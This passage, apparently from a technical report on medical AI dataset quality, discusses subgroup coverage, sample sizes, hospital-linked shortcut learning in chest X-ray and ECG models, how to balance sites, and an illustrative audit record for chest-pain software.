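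A search for combinations works only for recorded traits. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined 1.1 million skin images, many of which lacked skin type, age or sex. When the researchers estimated the missing values with software, the share of children rose only from 2.8% to 3.0%. That is reassuring about the overall proportions, but estimated traits are too uncertain to prove that a rare combination is present.

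### How many patients a cell needs

PTB-XL's 27,826 class labels run out quickly when a developer combines properties.

| Properties combined | Cells | Average labels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Five broad classes | 5 | 5,565 |
| Classes, two sexes, four age bands | 40 | 696 |
| The same, with 11 devices | 440 | 63 |
| The same, with 51 sites instead of devices | 2,040 | 14 |

Real cell sizes are much less even than these averages, so developers have to decide in advance which combinations matter. A reasonable start is to check class by each patient trait and class by each site, plus the few three-way combinations that a clinician considers risky.

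Shahbazi and colleagues contrast two ways to set the minimum size of a group. The representation rate sets it relative to other groups. If the smaller of two groups must be at least 80% as large as the other, a dataset of 1,000 people needs at least 445 men and 445 women. Coverage requires a fixed number, such as 100, whatever the size of the other groups. A fixed number suits clinical data better because a rare group can reach it without distorting the rest of the dataset.

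The usual fixed minimum is about 30 examples per combination, or 20 to 50 for a minor subgroup. Asudeh and colleagues tested this by training a model to predict reoffending with 0 to 80 Hispanic women in the training data. Accuracy for Hispanic women was below 50% when the training data included none and improved more slowly after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%. But they tested on only 20 Hispanic women, so each woman changed the result by five percentage points.

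Testing a model requires more patients than these rules suggest. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program for Assessing the Depth*, a study of early stomach cancer, calculated that it needed 68 cases to show that a sensitivity of about 85% was above 75%. The table applies the same method, the Wilson interval, to cells of other sizes.

| Patients with the disease in the cell | Detected by the model | Plausible range of sensitivity |
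|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 30 | 24 | 63% to 90% |
| 68 | 58 | 75% to 92% |
| 300 | 240 | 75% to 84% |

Thirty patients may be enough for a model to learn something about a group but too few to show that the model works for that group, so the developer should set separate minimums for the training and test data.

Even large studies can have too few cases in each subgroup to give reliable results. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, yet 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers. Among the 35 cancers from Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower with AI, but the true drop could have been anywhere from zero to 14.3 points. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found that 67% of the datasets used to validate tuberculosis software risked being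 too small to compare men and women. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, give an example in which 511 patients meet the overall minimum sample size for developing a model but include only about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

A cell with enough records can also mislead if the cells around it are out of proportion. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 records from each of two hospitals. At hospital A, 30% of the patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 2% do.

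| | With disease | Without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 4,900 |

Every cell has at least 100 records. But hospital A supplies 93.75% of the patients with the disease and only 41.7% of those without it. If a model gives everyone at A the same high risk and everyone at B the same low one, its AUC is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9375 - 0.417}{2} = 0.76$$

without using any medical information. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5.

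Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented this problem in chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% of images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Part of the gap arose because Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached an AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images, 0.733 on the NIH's and 0.815 on images from a third source in Indiana.

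To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Overall prevalence was 5% in every set, and only its split between the hospitals changed. We can add the AUC from predicting with the hospital alone.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
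| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the worst score on the original hospitals and the best in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the individual figures in the last column are imprecise, but the network did worse there with all four unbalanced sets.

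*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, a newer study in which adding outside cancers lowered the AUC, found the same kind of signal in breast X-rays. A model trained to identify which collection each image came from reached an AUC of 0.9998, although all the images had gone through identical preprocessing. Adding the outside images also reduced sensitivity for suspicious examinations at a fixed threshold, from 66% to between 53% and 55%.

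*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests checking for bias by testing whether a model can infer the dataset from the image alone. A model nearly always can. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) could tell two pairs of chest X-ray collections apart from a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. The cross-table is therefore more informative, because it shows how much a model would gain by recognising the site.

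Shortcuts can also arise within one hospital. Zech and colleagues' network identified without error whether a Mount Sinai image came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand. Treatment visible in an image can also act as a shortcut. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured an AUC for collapsed lung of 0.940 on images with a chest drain and 0.770 on those without. The cross-table should therefore include device, department and visible treatment wherever staff recorded them.

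### What balancing the sites costs

The simplest fix is to discard healthy patients from hospital B until the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Hospital B has 100 patients with the disease, so only 233 of its 4,900 healthy patients can stay. The dataset shrinks from 10,000 records to 5,333, and hospital B supplies 6% of them instead of half, so most of the variety it added is lost.

Weighting keeps every record, but to remove the link, each patient with the disease at B must count 15 times as much as one at A. The 1,600 patients with the disease then carry as much information as 375 equally weighted ones, by the formula for weighted samples in the previous section.

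Compton and colleagues measured these trade-offs on four chest X-ray collections and nine labels. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and scored each model by its accuracy in the worst of four groups, which were patients with and without the finding at each hospital. Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test set included that hospital. Discarding healthy patients to equalise prevalence helped in 45 of those 47 cases, but the result beat training on one hospital in only 33. Where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it removed so many records. Extra data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is easy to see, but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is hard to see.

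Another approach corrects the model's output instead of changing the data. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that a model with a shortcut has simply learned each group's prevalence in the training data. They trained a network on X-rays in which most collapsed lungs came with a drain and most other images had none. On test images that broke this pattern, its AUC was 0.23, far worse than guessing, because it ranked treated patients above untreated ones who needed help. They then recalibrated the predictions separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both. The AUC rose to 0.73 on the images that broke the pattern and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on those that followed it. The test set had only 100 images, and the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. Large pretrained networks did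 better but still needed the correction.

Finer labels also make coverage harder to achieve. Replacing PTB-XL's five classes with all 71 statements would increase the number of cells of class, sex, age band and device from 440 to 6,248. If the model outputs only broad classes, the developer can check coverage at that level.

### Measures that move together in PTB-XL

When Becker and colleagues restricted PTB-XL to a single device, they meant to change only the variety of devices. Other measures changed with it.

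| Measure | Full dataset | One device |
|---|---|---|
| Hill number for device | 5.59 | 1.00 |
| Imbalance ratio | 3.59 | 4.41 |
| Mean age | 62.8 | 70.9 |
| Average entropy of the signals | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Records | 21,837 | 4,048 |

The mean ages include the code 300 for the oldest patients, which exaggerates the age gap, but the gap is real. If the other patients' ages have a standard deviation of 17 years in both sets, the published means and standard deviations imply that the share of records with this code rose from about 1.3% to 2.1% and the average age of everyone else rose from about 60 to 66.

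A model trained on the single-device subset might perform worse because of the device, the older patients, the scarcer classes, the noisier signals or the smaller number of records, and this comparison cannot separate these causes. Becker and colleagues suggest that the patients or their diagnoses, rather than the device, may explain the higher entropy.

A fairer test would match each of the 4,048 recordings with one made on another device, from a patient of the same sex, age band and diagnosis. The developer would train one model on each set and test both on the same patients. Any remaining difference in performance would be more likely to come from the device, though the two sets could still differ in ways nobody recorded. Zech and colleagues followed the same principle when they kept the number of patients and the overall prevalence fixed and varied only the link between hospital and disease.

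### Combined scores or a written judgement

Metric Hub has no pass marks and no overall score. Becker and colleagues suggest three ways to combine the measures in future: a weighted average, a traffic-light rating with a minimum for each measure, and a grade like the Nutri-Score on food packaging. They say researchers must first find out how each property affects a model on its own.

A weighted average is the riskiest of the three, because a strength in one measure can offset a disqualifying weakness in another. Marks of 10, 10, 10 and 2 average 8, the same as four marks of 8, even if the 2 means that the dataset has no women with infarction. The risk is greater when the measures are entangled, because an average can then penalise one decision several times. In the single-device subset, it would do so under variety, class balance and size.

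Traffic-light ratings show each failure, which a single grade would hide, but someone still has to set the limits for each colour. A single grade would also be valid for only one intended use.

The alternative is a written judgement for each measure. *A Framework for Transparent Reporting of Data Quality Analysis* (2026) notes that there is no universal standard for whether data are fit for use, and advises organisations to document their decision rules. Written judgements are the better choice for now because readers can see and challenge the reason for each decision, though they take longer and two reviewers may disagree. They can also be vague enough to excuse any result, so the developer should set the limit for each measure before calculating its value. Colours are harmless as labels beside the text. The overall verdict should depend on the worst result that matters for the intended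 use, not on the average.

A developer can set a limit from a clinician's tolerance for error, a sample size calculation, or an experiment. In the experiment, the developer removes women with infarction from the training data in steps, retrains the model each time, and notes when its sensitivity for women drops below the level that clinicians accept.

### A model audit record

The record below applies this to the chest-pain software, using an invented dataset of one ECG from each of 10,000 patients at hospitals A and B. The disease is infarction.

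| Measure | Reference | Value | Limit and reason | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class balance: share with infarction | 10% of arrivals at the six departments | 16% | no fixed limit, because the odds correction can undo the difference | reweight: multiply predicted odds by 0.58 |
| Size: training patients with infarction | sample size formula | 1,600, equivalent to 375 after weighting the sites | 200, to limit overfitting with 20 parameters | none |
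| Granularity: fresh infarction or old scar | separate labels | hospital B uses one label for both | separate labels, because only a fresh infarction needs the alarm | reject B's 100 infarction labels until a cardiologist rereads the ECGs |
| Variety: ECG machines | five models in the six departments | three of the five | all five, because manufacturers filter signals differently | narrow the intended use to departments with those three |
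| Coverage: women aged 75 and over with infarction in the test set | cross-table | 24 | 68, to show that a sensitivity of 85% is above 75% | collect 44 more |
| Link between site and class: AUC of the hospital alone | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.56, which a real difference of 8% against 12% between departments would produce | reweight, then test at a third hospital |

Developers could use this dataset for training after the corrections, but the test data are not yet sufficient to release the software. Rejecting a whole dataset makes sense when neither weighting nor collecting more data can make it fit for the purpose. For example, PTB-XL would be unsuitable for testing this software because its recordings are decades old.

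Becker and colleagues urge developers to record why they chose each measure, its settings, any thresholds and the schedule for repeating it. The settings include the age bands, the order of the Hill number and the base of the logarithm. Developers also need to record the dataset's version number, because correcting labels can change the results. If the cardiologist decides that 40 of hospital B's 100 infarctions are old scars, B's prevalence falls from 2% to 1.2%, the AUC for predicting infarction from the hospital alone rises to 0.77, and the developer has to recalculate the weights and the effective sample size.
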